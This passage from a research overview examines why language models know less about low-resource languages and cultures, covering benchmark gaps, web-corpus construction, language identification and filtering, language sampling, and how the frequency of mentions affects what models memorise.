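| Llama-2-7B with preference training | 39.9 | 41.9 | 39.2 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 66.3 | 69.3 | 29.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 58.6 | 67.0 | 66.1 |
| Vicuna-13B | 74.5 | 75.3 | 74.3 |
| ChatGPT | 93.6 | 93.5 | 92.1 |

The large fall for Llama-2-7B-chat came entirely from lower recall. Its precision on low-resource countries was 87.0%, about the same as on high-resource ones, but it accepted only 20.7% of the true statements. Llama-2-13B-chat's recall fell similarly, from 80.9% to 20.5%. This looks like the pattern scarce data should produce, with models rejecting customs they had rarely or never seen.

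The other rows make that explanation doubtful. Vicuna is Llama 2 with further training on conversations between users and ChatGPT, so the two share their pretraining. Yet Vicuna-7B scored 66.1 on low-resource countries, which was twice Llama-2-7B-chat's score and higher than its own score on high-resource countries. Those conversations are unlikely to have taught it much about Laos or Bhutan. The version of Llama-2-7B that Fung and colleagues describe as trained on human preferences did about equally poorly at all three levels. If missing text in pretraining were the main cause of the fall, all versions of the model should show it. More probably, Llama's chat versions had learned some of these customs but tended to answer "false" when a statement looked unfamiliar.

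F-scores can also mislead because they ignore the false statements that a model correctly rejects. If half the statements were true, a program that accepted every statement would score 66.7, higher than several models in the table. Vicuna-7B did better than that program, since 81.3% of the low-resource statements it accepted were true, but its F-score alone does not show this.

ChatGPT lost only 1.5 points between the high and low levels. It may have had an advantage, because a language model generated the false statements and GPT-4, from the same company, screened them. Even so, it accepted 90.1% of the true statements about low-resource countries (its recall), and those came from Wikipedia rather than a language model.

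All these models are now several generations old. Shen and colleagues have newer results for models they trained with their own method, using three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The smallest, with 8 billion weights, fell from 81.5 on high-resource countries to 72.7 on low-resource ones. The 14-billion version fell from 85.1 to 76.5, and the 32-billion version from 92.4 to 88.6. Recall fell at every size. The gap still exists in these newer models and is smallest in the largest one, though the extra training makes it hard to know how the ordinary versions would do. Shen and colleagues also list a model called "GPT-4", but its scores are identical to ChatGPT's from 2024, so that row is not a new result.

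Putting countries in the wrong group can also distort the gap. If Serbia is well documented, including it in the low group raises that group's average and makes the gap look smaller than it would with only Laos and Bhutan. Reporting a score for each country would avoid this and let researchers regroup the countries by any criterion.

### AI use where the main language has little text

Resource levels also help researchers study who uses AI. Misra and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, expected people to use AI less in countries where the main language is low-resource, because models work less well in those languages. They tested this with Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people who use AI in 147 countries and economies.

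Misra and colleagues classed nine major languages as high-resource, including English, Spanish, French, Russian, Mandarin and Japanese. They classed Arabic, Hindi, Turkish, Polish and many others as medium-resource, and most of the world's languages, such as Chichewa and Guarani, as low-resource. They judged each language by how much digital text it has and how well leading models handle it, again without publishing cut-offs. To find each country's dominant language, they had GPT-5 read the CIA World Factbook, a reference work on countries. Any country whose dominant language was not on the high or medium list was classed as low-resource by default.

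That default seems to have mislabeled at least one country. Indonesia, which has about 280 million people, is labeled low even though Indonesian is on the medium list, perhaps because GPT-5 returned the name "Bahasa Indonesia" instead.

In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in the low-resource language countries, compared with 21.3% in the others. Much of this 11.4-percentage-point gap could reflect poverty, so Misra and colleagues controlled for GDP per person, access to electricity and the internet, and the age of the population. In their main analysis, they gave the most weight to higher-resource countries that resembled the low-resource ones in these respects, and the remaining gap was 2.1 points. They estimate that about 12.1% of people in the low-resource language countries would use AI if language were not a barrier, instead of 10.0%, an increase of roughly 20%.

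Comparing similar countries removed most of the raw difference. The remaining gap is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for chance variation) of about 0.4 to 3.8 points. Misra and colleagues tried three other statistical methods and got gaps between 1.7 and 2.3 points, but for two of them the interval just included zero. After weighting, the comparison group carried only as much information as about 21 countries.

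The controls leave out literacy and schooling, which probably affect AI use and tend to be lower in many countries with low-resource languages. This omission could make the language gap look too large. The way some countries are labeled could also hide part of the gap. South Sudan and the two Congos count as high-resource, so if few people there use AI, they lower that group's average. Misra and colleagues report similar or larger gaps when countries are classified in other ways, and no clear change in the gap between 2024 and 2025.

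The study concludes that the only solution is to build better training datasets for low-resource languages. Its data do not show this, because they measure how many people use AI and not how good its answers are. People in Malawi may use AI less because it writes poor Chichewa, because it gives poor answers about Malawi, or because a subscription costs too much. A better test would compare AI use in a country before and after a model improved in the local language, while prices and internet access stayed the same.

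## Why some communities have little text in training corpora

Chichewa, the most widely spoken language of Malawi, barely appears in the web text that developers use to train language models. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) tried to match each of 30.9 billion web documents to a country. It matched 546 Chichewa documents to Malawi and 1.33 billion English documents to the United Kingdom, which has only about three times as many people.

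Several factors limit how much text from a community reaches a model. For example, many Malawians are offline, and many of those online write in English rather than Chichewa. Crawlers miss some of the Chichewa pages that exist, and software labels others as the wrong language. Developers then decide how often the model trains on the remaining text.

### What people write on the web

The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet (ITU, 2026). The share is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. In cities it is 82%, compared with 63% in rural areas. Much of what a model learns about village life therefore probably comes from townspeople and visitors.

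Most of what people do online adds nothing to a training corpus. For example, chats in messaging apps are private, and videos are not text. Writing articles or editing Wikipedia takes time and a decent connection. In the least developed countries, ITU puts the median price of a mobile data plan at 6.1% of average income, three times the usual affordability target. At that price, people are less likely to blog about subjects such as local cooking.

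Some communities also write down less of their culture. Where people pass on songs, genealogies and rituals by speaking, a text corpus will miss them unless somebody transcribes them. Everyday customs often go unwritten in any community. Few people write down how much money to bring to a funeral, for example, because their neighbours already know. In a country where 50 million people write online, somebody will eventually mention it, but this is less likely in a small community.

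Schools and governments influence which language people write. In much of Africa, children speak one language at home and learn to write mainly in another, usually English, French or Portuguese. Laws and exam papers are also often in the school language. A Malawian journalist who describes a wedding in English instead of Chichewa still documents the wedding, but the article joins an enormous English corpus that is mostly about other places. Writing in English therefore reduces the amount of Chichewa text more than it reduces the information available about Malawi.

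The text a community does have can be split across scripts and spellings. A person whose phone has no keyboard for their script may type in Latin letters, and spellings vary between writers. Some languages are written in two scripts, officially or by habit. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) keeps a separate corpus for each combination of language and script. Its Uzbek text is split into 545 million words in Cyrillic and 687 million in Latin letters, so the same dish or holiday appears under two spellings.

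Wikipedia fills some of these gaps for large languages. But most languages have no edition, and some editions are tiny, like the Somali one.

The web can also contain more pages in a small language than its speakers have written, because website owners use translation software to publish the same page in dozens of languages, often to attract visitors from search engines. Al Ghussin and colleagues found 83 combinations of language and country in which every document came from a single website, typically a multilingual portal or a site that mass-produces machine translations. A translated page about Thanksgiving turkey adds to a language's page count but contains nothing about its speakers' own holidays. The translations are often poor, because the translation systems were trained on little text in these languages.

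### Web text compared with speakers

English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*. About 1.5 billion people, less than a fifth of humanity, speak English, most of them as a second language.

Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* covers languages that each make up less than 0.1% of the pages in a Common Crawl archive from August 2026. The total of 1.7 billion speakers is rough because it comes from an unofficial tally whose published table gives speaker numbers for only seven of the 122 languages below that threshold. The page shares come from Common Crawl itself and are more reliable, apart from errors in language detection.

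FineWeb2 has 74.6 billion words of Dutch for about 25 million native speakers, or roughly 3,000 words each. It has 934 million words of Gujarati for 56 million native speakers, or about 17 each. Icelandic, with fewer than 400,000 native speakers, has 1.7 billion words, almost twice as many as Gujarati. These counts come after filtering, so they partly reflect what the software kept, but no plausible filter accounts for the roughly 175-fold gap per speaker between Dutch and Gujarati.

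Surveys that count websites instead of pages can exaggerate the dominance of English. OBDILCI's *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* estimates that 15% of websites exist in more than one language, with an average of five languages each. Counting such a site only as English leaves out its other languages. Counting pages avoids this if the crawler finds every version.

### From links to labelled pages

The October 2026 archive from Common Crawl has 2.16 billion pages, which is only part of the public web. A crawler finds pages by following links from a set of starting pages. Common Crawl has described a crawl that started mainly from the homepages of the 60 million top-ranked hosts and domains and went at most six links deep. Sites rank highly when many other sites link to them, so the crawl could easily miss a parish newsletter in a small language if no larger sites link to it. Common Crawl also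 used 2 million pages in 130 languages as starting points, which should help, and *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026) describes further work on languages that web datasets often overlook.

Corpus builders then need to identify the language of each page. Most identification programs compare short sequences of letters on the page with those typical of each language on their list. The program behind mC4, a multilingual corpus from Google, lists 107 languages, while GlotLID, which Penedo and colleagues chose for FineWeb2, lists about 1,880. If a page's language is not on the list, the program either discards the page or files it under another language. In tests, models trained on text selected by GlotLID were better for larger languages than models trained on an older program's selections, but slightly worse for smaller languages. Penedo and colleagues accepted this in order to cover more languages.

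The programs also attach a confidence score to each label. mC4 includes only pages that scored above 0.7, whatever the language. Penedo and colleagues set a different cut-off for each language, at the median score minus one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. Separate cut-offs matter because languages with close relatives tend to get low scores even when the label is right. Russian and Arabic models did best with cut-offs above 0.8. The best cut-off for Swahili was around 0.3, and even that removed almost 65% of the pages labelled as Swahili.

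Another problem for small languages is that mislabelled text from a larger, similar language can outnumber the real text. Gilaki, a language of northern Iran, shares most of its alphabet with Persian, and FineWeb2 has 59 million Persian documents. If a language-identification program mislabelled one in a thousand of these as Gilaki, the Gilaki corpus would gain 59,000 wrong documents, probably far more than the number of real ones. Developers who test the program on equal numbers of pages per language won't see this problem, because their test contains as much Gilaki as Persian.

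Penedo and colleagues tried to remove such mistakes by keeping documents with at least one word that is common in the target language and rare in others, or with a web address that points to the language. They asked native speakers to check 2,000 documents in each of three small languages:

| Language | Correctly labelled before the word filter | Correctly labelled after it |
|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% |
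| Gilaki | 2.1% | 27.2% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% |

The filter worked well for Bavarian but hardly at all for Moroccan Arabic. FineWeb2 lists 2.4 million documents in Moroccan Arabic. If the audit is representative, only about 100,000 of these are really in Moroccan Arabic, so the published total is more than 20 times too high. This estimate is rough because the audit found only about 35 genuine documents.

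Other entries in FineWeb2 look doubtful too. It lists more text in Middle High German, a medieval language (3.41 GB), than in Swahili (3.08 GB). The documents labelled Middle High German average about 6,000 words each. Some may be digitised manuscripts, but most are more likely mislabelled. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) should make these errors easier to catch, since it tests language identification programs on real web pages in 109 languages, with help from speakers' groups.

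### Duplicates and quality filters

The same press release or software manual can appear on thousands of sites. Penedo and colleagues look for documents that share many five-word sequences, group them and keep one from each group. Removing duplicates improved the models for some languages but did little for others, and the difference had no clear connection to resource level.

Quality filters then remove menus, spam and gibberish. They use simple measurements, such as average word length, how often lines repeat and how many lines end in punctuation. Developers originally chose the limits on these measurements for English, and they can fail badly for other languages. Chinese words have fewer characters than English ones and German words have more, so word-length limits that are sensible for English would reject good text in either language.

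To adapt the limits to each language, Penedo and colleagues compared several statistical rules by training 207 small models on differently filtered text. They chose a separate rule for each group of filters. One sets the limit so that it would remove the worst 10% of a reference text in that language, usually its Wikipedia. Another sets the limit to remove the same fraction of that reference text as the English limit removes in English. A third sets limits for repetition from the typical values in the language's own web pages.

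Penedo and colleagues also require each document to contain at least two of the language's most common words, which catches gibberish and mislabelled pages. They found those words by counting word frequencies in reference texts. Some small Wikipedias contained so much English that English words ended up on the lists, and the team had to correct for this. Using Wikipedia as the reference could also penalise text that is unlike an encyclopedia, such as a transcribed folk tale with many repeated lines.

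The adapted filters improved test scores in all nine languages used to design them, from Chinese and Russian to Swahili and Telugu. Models trained on FineWeb2 beat those trained on earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages. For some languages, a corpus that specialists had built by hand worked better than FineWeb2. The tests covered reading comprehension, reasoning and general knowledge, and Penedo and colleagues didn't select them for cultural content. A filter could therefore raise the scores while removing descriptions of local customs, without the tests showing the loss.

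Some duplicates were put back after filtering. In French, the filters had rejected an unusually large share of documents that had either no copies or a great many. Documents whose number of copies fell in the range with the fewest rejections, proportionally, went into the French corpus ten times, while those in ranges with high rejection rates went in once. Repeating documents this way raised scores in most languages. It may also work against local knowledge, because a post about a village festival counts once if nobody copied it, while a news story that a few sites reprinted can count ten times.

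### What remains for small languages

FineWeb2 contains 5 billion documents in 1,868 combinations of language and script, drawn from 96 Common Crawl archives from 2013 to April 2024. It excludes English, which has its own corpus, FineWeb. Russian has the most text in FineWeb2.

| Language | Documents | Words | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 699 million | 589 billion | 5,820 GB |
| Hindi | 22 million | 11.2 billion | 121 GB |
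| Swahili | 1.2 million | 570 million | 3.08 GB |
| Amharic | 428,000 | 240 million | 2.49 GB |

The collection has about 2,450 times as many words in Russian as in Amharic, the most widely used language of Ethiopia, although Russian has only around four times as many speakers. The Amharic corpus is still among the 80 largest in the collection. Only 203 of the 1,868 corpora have at least 10,000 documents, and around 640 have 100 or fewer.

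Much of the text in the smaller corpora has little to do with the people who speak the language. In 70% of the 1,868 corpora, more than half of the documents come from Bible sites or from Wikipedia and its sister projects. Most of these documents are from the Bible sites, because missionaries have translated the Bible into languages with almost no other written text. A model can learn grammar and vocabulary from a New Testament in a language of Papua New Guinea, but not how the people who speak it marry, because the weddings in the text take place in Galilee.

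Part of this dominance comes from the software. For many small languages, the only clean text available to train GlotLID was the Bible, so it probably recognises biblical prose more easily than a forum post in the same language. The program could be missing more varied writing. Penedo and colleagues inspected over 500 languages by hand, but they could only see text the program had kept.

### How developers mix languages

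Developers rarely train a multilingual model on each language in proportion to its text. If they did, it would see almost nothing of the small ones. A common rule for the share of training text that comes from language i is:

p_i = n_i^a / Σ_j n_j^a

Here n_i is the number of tokens available in language i, and the sum runs over all languages. Developers choose the exponent a, usually between 0 and 1. At a = 1, each language's share of the training data matches its share of the available tokens, and at a = 0 all languages get equal shares. Google used 0.7 for mBERT, and Facebook used 0.3 for XLM-R.

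Suppose a model trains on two languages, one with 10 billion tokens and one with 10 million, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. At a = 0.3, the ratio shrinks to 1,000^0.3, or 7.9 to 1, so the small language supplies 11.2% of the training tokens. In a training run of 10 billion tokens, that is 1.12 billion tokens from a corpus of 10 million, so the model trains on the whole corpus about 112 times.

| Exponent a | Small language's share | Times the model reads its text |
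|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.8% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 31 |
| 0.3 | 11.2% | 112 |
| 0 | 50% | 500 |

The extra training on the small language replaces some training on the large one. At a = 0.3, the model trains on 8.88 billion of the large language's 10 billion tokens. It gets more practice in the small language but no new information, because it sees the same pages again. If the small language's corpus is mostly scripture, lowering the exponent mostly repeats scripture.

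The same calculation for real corpora gives less extreme numbers. If the training data were only the Russian and Amharic text in FineWeb2, setting a = 0.3 would raise Amharic's share from 0.04% to 8.8%. In a training run of 100 billion words, the model would go through the Amharic corpus about 37 times.

English has usually made up a very large share of training text. It accounted for about 93% of the training text for GPT-3 and about 90% for Llama 2 and Claude 2, according to figures collected in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026). Those models date from 2020 to 2023, and most leading developers no longer publish such figures.

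Changing the exponent doesn't change the balance of countries within a language. Raising the share of Spanish gives a model more text from Spain and Peru in the same proportion as before. Nayeem and Rafiei measured one such imbalance in English by counting matches for 1,813 pairs of American and British words and spellings, such as "color" and "colour". The American share of matches ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in a corpus of books. British conventions are also standard in India and Nigeria, so the imbalance affects many people outside Britain. An Indian writer can describe Diwali in American spelling, though, so spelling doesn't show what a text is about.

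### Which regions and topics the text covers

A corpus sorted by language can't show how much text is about Malawi or Peru. Al Ghussin and colleagues tried to add this information to FineWeb and FineWeb2 using only web addresses. An address can name a country, as in pwc.com/uk, or end in a national code such as .fr. For less obvious addresses, they built a table of 1.3 million address patterns from earlier Common Crawl records, using clues such as a site's declared language setting.

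This gave a country to 7.9 billion documents, or 25.6% of the total. Many addresses don't indicate a country. For the same reason, Common Crawl can't assign .com sites to a continent in its own statistics. The labels are also rough. In a sample of 1,000 addresses from the highest confidence group, the label matched the page's declared region in 41% of the cases where there was one. It matched the server's location in 22%. The server mismatches are weak evidence of error, since a Kenyan newspaper may rent a server in Ireland, but the 41% match with declared regions is low enough to be a concern.

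They then looked at topics in 5,954 combinations of language and country that had at least 500 usable documents. They took up to 10,000 documents from each and used software to group them into as many as 200 topics. They matched the topics to 14 cultural categories, such as knowledge, norms and morals, dialects and relationships, and had a language model check nearly all the matches.

Dividing the world into 19 regions gives 266 pairs of region and category. Every pair had at least 50 documents, the minimum that Al Ghussin and colleagues required. An earlier version of the study, which used about a fiftieth of the English text, had found no adequate evidence for the Caribbean in any category. The full English corpus filled those gaps:

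| Region | Documents in English | Documents in the region's other main languages |
|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 719 million | 0.3 million |
| Caribbean | 66.5 million | 3.6 million |
| Middle Africa | 20.5 million | 1.6 million |
| Central America | 18.8 million | 33.9 million |
| Central Asia | 4.7 million | 15.7 million |

The amount of text varies more than a hundredfold across the 19 regions. The table also shows why language labels are a poor guide to a region's coverage. Nearly all the Caribbean text in the corpus is in English, so someone who looked only for Haitian Creole, Spanish or French would conclude that the region has almost no text online.

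Some of that English text may have nothing to do with the region. English is not the main language of most of Middle Africa. For years, a company gave anyone in the world free addresses ending in .ga, .cf and .gq, the country codes of Gabon, the Central African Republic and Equatorial Guinea. Al Ghussin and colleagues ignore several endings that outsiders often use, such as .tv and .ai, but these three are not among their examples. If they counted outsiders' sites with these endings, their figure for Middle Africa is too high.

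The finding that every region has text in every category is weaker than it sounds. The method spreads each topic across all 14 categories, often almost evenly, so any region with millions of documents will pass a threshold of 50 documents per category. Chichewa in Malawi has 546 documents, which would be 39 per category if split evenly, and it falls short in all 14.

People also struggled to apply the categories. When two annotators sorted 100 topics, their agreement score was 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The final automatic labels matched their consensus only 22.4% of the time. Al Ghussin and colleagues therefore randomly reassigned topics 1,000 times to reflect this error rate. All 266 pairs stayed above the threshold every time, even when each topic counted toward only one category.

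Results for single countries were less stable. With topics spread across categories, 9.6% of the pairings of a category with a language-country combination had too little text. When each topic counted toward only one category, the figure rose to 51.5%. It is therefore safe to conclude that evidence exists for every topic in the Caribbean as a whole, but this may be false for about half of what a researcher would want to know about individual communities.

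The text from one country can also come from very few sources. A typical language-country combination draws on 116 websites, and in 34% of combinations a single site supplies more than half of the documents. In those cases, one newspaper or government portal can largely determine what a model learns about a place.

Even so, the labels reflect real differences between countries that share a language. Al Ghussin and colleagues measured how much the mix of categories differed between countries, on a scale from 0 to 1. English documents from India and the United States differed by 0.071, and Arabic documents from Egypt and Morocco by 0.079. Two random halves of one country's documents usually differed by less than 0.002. Egyptian text is therefore a poor substitute for Moroccan text.

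Finally, they compared the corpus with 277 cultural benchmarks and found that 56 of the 266 pairs had text but no benchmark. The Caribbean had no benchmark in 11 of the 14 categories, and Central America had none in 10. For these regions, researchers often can't check whether a model has learned from the text that exists.

### Cultural content after pretraining

Even when a community's text is included in pretraining, the data developers add afterwards can reduce its influence. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used Cohere's language model Command A to tag 5.6 million examples from ten datasets by whether the content was cultural, which place it concerned, and its subject area. The table shows results for five training sets.

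| Dataset | Use in training | Share tagged as cultural |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Fine-tuning on instructions | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Fine-tuning on reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya Dataset | Fine-tuning on instructions written by a multilingual community | 68.0% |

In Sahu and colleagues' totals, the share of cultural text drops sharply after pretraining. They describe a steady decline from pretraining through to reasoning data, but UltraFeedback has a higher share than Dolci, which comes before it in their sequence. The Aya Dataset shows that the drop can be avoided, since its contributors wrote their own questions in many languages and most of what they wrote was cultural.

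Subject matter explains much of the decline in the share of text that depends on culture. Mathematics makes up less than 0.1% of the tagged CulturaX documents, but 42% of Dolci and 89% of OpenThoughts, and few maths problems depend on culture. The share also falls within individual subjects, such as the humanities and arts, where it drops from 88% in CulturaX to 49% in Dolci and 36% in UltraFeedback.

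Sahu and colleagues' method of measuring the share somewhat exaggerates its decline. They tagged whole web pages for pretraining but only the user's prompt for fine-tuning, and a long page is much more likely to mention a holiday or a local dish than a one-line question. They also defined culture broadly. For example, they tagged a request to translate a line about a knight and a "crescent king" into Brazilian Portuguese as cultural content about Brazil. Human annotators often disagreed about the cultural tags, with agreement scores between 0.24 and 0.57 depending on the language, though in most languages they agreed much more about places.

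The objection about length applies less to a comparison with what people ask. Sahu and colleagues tagged real conversations that users had shared, again looking only at the users' messages, and found that 23.9% were cultural, about twice the share in Dolci. Developers who fine-tune on data like Dolci are therefore training models on a smaller share of cultural questions than users ask.

Place tags show which countries dominate the cultural documents in each language. In the Spanish part of CulturaX, 31.5% of cultural documents with a place concern Spain, 13.5% Mexico and 12.5% Argentina, although Mexico has more than twice Spain's population. Colombia and Chile follow with 4.5% and 4.0%. Peru has more people than Chile but isn't in the top five. Arabic is less concentrated, with Egypt first at 18.7%. Amharic is more concentrated, with 73.4% of its cultural documents concerning Ethiopia. An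 extra Amharic page is therefore much more likely to be about Ethiopia than an extra Spanish page is to be about Peru.

India is the most common place overall, ahead of the United States, partly because Sahu and colleagues sampled 100,000 English documents and about 10,000 from each of the other languages, which favours a country with many written languages. A developer training on all of CulturaX would use a much higher proportion of English text. Adding languages increased the number of places represented, but beyond a certain point it did not raise the overall share of cultural content.

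Sahu and colleagues also tested whether the tags could help in fine-tuning. They further trained a small multilingual model on only the cultural examples from a partly translated version of Dolci. Its score on NormAd, a test of social norms, rose by 0.2 points, and its mathematics score fell by 5. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned on the full dataset with the tags written into the examples, which raised the NormAd score by 8 points compared with the same data without tags.

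The score on BLEnD, a test of everyday facts about different countries, fell by about a point with each method. Labels can help a model use the examples it has, but they don't add missing facts. Translating English prompts into 66 languages is unlikely to add many either.

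## How the frequency of text about a culture affects what a model learns

A model may not learn a fact about a community even when the fact appears in its training corpus. How well it learns about a dish or a garment depends heavily on how often the corpus mentions that item, and these counts are as unequal as the sizes of the corpora.

### Why common text dominates training

The goal of pretraining is to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the corpus:

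L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token, given the tokens before it)

The sum runs over all N tokens in the corpus, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token adds almost nothing to the loss when p is close to 1, and the amount it adds grows large as p approaches 0.

Every token has the same weight, so a fact's influence depends on how often it comes up. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, show this by writing the loss as a sum over the different things a model could learn:

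L = Σ π_k × ℓ_k

Here π_k is how often item k comes up, and ℓ_k is the model's loss when it does.

Suppose a corpus mentions one dish 10,000 times and another 10 times, and the model at first gives each name a probability of 1% where it should appear. The training loss is then 4.61 per mention (−ln 0.01). Raising the probability to 50% lowers the loss to 0.69, a reduction of about 3.91 per mention. Over the whole corpus, the reduction is about 39,100 for the common dish and 39 for the rare one. Raising the common dish's probability from 50% to 50.2% would also lower the total loss by about 39.

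After "At the wedding, the family served", the word "rice" will be right more often than the name of any one local dish. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare facts, describes how models can often lower the loss by predicting a generic continuation instead of the true rare name.

Averaging only partly explains why a model fails to learn the rare dish. Each mention changes the model's weights, but the change usually fades. If it lasted, a model with spare capacity could still achieve the saving of 39, even though it is small.

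### Forgetting between mentions

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured this fading with invented facts. They resumed pretraining from saved copies of OLMo models, whose training data is public, and inserted passages containing these facts into the normal training text. One example was about the fortieth government of Mars. The model trained on some passages once and on others ten times, with 100 training steps between repetitions. A step is one update of the model's weights, in this case after a batch of about 4 million tokens.

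Each time the model trained on a passage, the probability it gave to the invented facts jumped, then fell as training continued on other text. The decline slowed over time, with the model losing roughly as much of the gain between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. If the model trained on the passage again before the gain had disappeared, the next gain added to what was left.

Chang and colleagues propose a "learnability threshold" based on this pattern. If the interval between mentions of a fact is longer than the threshold, the model loses each gain before the next mention and never learns the fact, however long it trains. A training run of 2 trillion tokens has 500,000 steps at this batch size. The dish with 10,000 mentions would appear every 50 steps on average, and the dish with 10 mentions every 50,000.

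The threshold is a hypothesis, and Chang and colleagues did not test it by spacing facts increasingly far apart. They measured probabilities and did not check whether the model could state the facts. The threshold also depends on how developers train the model. With batches one sixteenth the size, the estimated time until a gain in probability disappeared was dozens of times shorter. The model also usually forgot passages more slowly when each repetition was a paraphrase. A model may therefore retain a custom for longer if ten people describe it in their own words than if it appears in ten copies of the same article.

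Huang and colleagues tested the effect of the interval between examples more directly. They added an artificial task to OLMo's pretraining, in which the model had to learn an ordering of 100 random tokens from examples. In one run they inserted one example in every batch, and in others they inserted groups of examples at longer intervals, up to 100 examples every 100 batches. The total number of examples was the same, but the models with long gaps ended up worse at the task, while short gaps made almost no difference.

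How well a model remembers something also depends on when in training it is mentioned. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), which describes a model trained to retrieve web pages, found that the model best retained the pages it had trained on late, provided the learning rate (which sets the size of the weight changes) was still high enough to learn them. Forgetting tracked the learning rate summed over the steps since the model last trained on a page more closely than it tracked the number of steps. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so a model could remember one dish better than another even if each is mentioned ten times, depending on when those mentions occur.

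More training helps only up to a point. *Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) simulated 10,000 separate memories that all faded steadily. A few came up very often, but most came up rarely. Longer training at first preserved rarer memories, but fading eventually limited how rare a memory could be and still be preserved.

### How accuracy rises with the number of mentions

To measure how the number of times a fact is mentioned affects a model's accuracy, researchers need training text in which they can count the mentions. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight small models on English Wikipedia and tested them on multiple-choice questions about facts, such as which city is the capital of Uganda. They counted a mention whenever both parts of a fact, such as Uganda and Kampala, appeared in the same sentence.

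On facts with fewer than 1,024 mentions, the models scored between 26% and 33%. On facts with more, they scored between 79% and 89%. Christoph and colleagues summarise the relationship with a formula for the chance of a correct answer after x mentions:

F(x) = 1 − 0.88 ÷ (1 + x)^α

A higher α means that the model learns more from each mention. The best model, with 360 million weights, had an α of 0.120, which gives these values:

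| Mentions | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 71% |

Each tenfold increase in mentions improves accuracy less than the one before, so the first hundred documents about a little-known dish should help much more than another hundred about pizza. The curve is approximate and underestimates accuracy on common facts, since the same model scored 85% on facts with at least 1,024 mentions.

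Larger models did better mainly on rare facts. In all four designs tested, the bigger version scored between 2.4 and 3.7 points higher than the smaller one on facts with fewer than 1,024 mentions. On common facts, two of the bigger versions did better and two did worse. But the models were tiny by current standards, and the facts were the kind found in encyclopedias.

### Tracing answers about 110 cultures to the corpus

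In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) asked which of OLMo-7B's associations with a culture came from text in its training corpus, Dolma. They treated each of 110 countries and territories as one culture.

The researchers gave the model text to complete, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". A similar prompt was about what the neighbour was wearing. They collected 300 completions per culture for each topic, then used another language model to pick out the foods and garments, such as miso soup and kimonos. They call these symbols.

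They then decided whether the model had memorised the link between a symbol and a culture:

1. They searched Dolma for documents containing both the symbol and the name of the country or nationality.
2. They kept a document if the two appeared within 2,048 tokens of each other and it named that culture at least as often as all others combined. If it named the culture only half to one times as often, the symbol and the name had to be within two sentences of each other.
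3. They divided the number of documents they had kept by the number of all documents containing the symbol. This gave the culture's contribution score.
4. They compared the scores of all the cultures for which the model had produced the symbol. A symbol counted as memorised for a culture whose score was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average. If the model had produced it for five cultures or fewer, the highest score counted, as long as it was above 1/110.

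By this test, the model had memorised biryani for India, while roast turkey did not stand out for any culture. To check the labels, Li and colleagues asked 257 people born in eight of the countries and living in the United States whether each symbol was typical of their culture. Their answers matched the labels well for clothing (F-score 0.845) and less well for food (0.670). Some mismatches were reasonable, such as the test linking business suits to Japan, where many people wear them but few would call them traditionally Japanese.

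The more documents mentioned a culture, the more symbols the model had memorised for it. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of two lists, was 0.670 for food and 0.540 for clothing. Document counts therefore account for about 45% of the variation in the food ranking and 29% in the clothing ranking. The correlations barely changed when Li and colleagues lowered the cut-off from 2.6 to 2. In a check of only ten cultures with a newer version of OLMo, the correlations were 0.829 for food and 0.591 for clothing.

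For food, 13 of the 110 cultures had no memorised symbols, and the average per culture was about 11. For clothing, 65 had none, and the average was about 2. Mexico, India, Japan, Morocco and Nigeria had the most memorised foods, although Morocco and Nigeria would not be in the top five if the cultures were ranked by economic development.

Part of the correlation may come from the method. When two cultures share a dish, the one with more documents tends to get the higher contribution score, so the test is likely to assign the dish to the better-documented culture. Biryani is a staple in Pakistan too, yet the test counts it as borrowed from India when the model gives it for a Pakistani neighbour. A symbol that the model produced for only six or seven cultures can also never count as memorised, because the cut-off is 2.6 standard deviations above the average and no score in so small a set can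 be that high.

### Generic answers and borrowed symbols

When the model did not produce a memorised symbol, it usually gave a generic answer. The table shows the share of responses in each category.

| Type of response | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Generic items produced for at least half of the cultures, such as chicken or jeans | 79.2% | 91.1% |
| Symbols memorised for another culture | 11% | 4% |
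| Vaguer versions of memorised symbols, such as "robe" for a kimono | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Symbols memorised for the culture in question | 4.1% | 0.8% |

The averages hide large differences. Memorised foods made up 42.2% of the responses for Mexico and none of those for Trinidad and Tobago.

Frequency explains much of the preference for generic items. Almost all the generic clothing words appeared in the corpus at least 1,000 times as often as the memorised ones. The more an item outnumbered the memorised symbols, the more cultures it tended to come up for, with a rank correlation of 0.551 for clothing and 0.519 for food.

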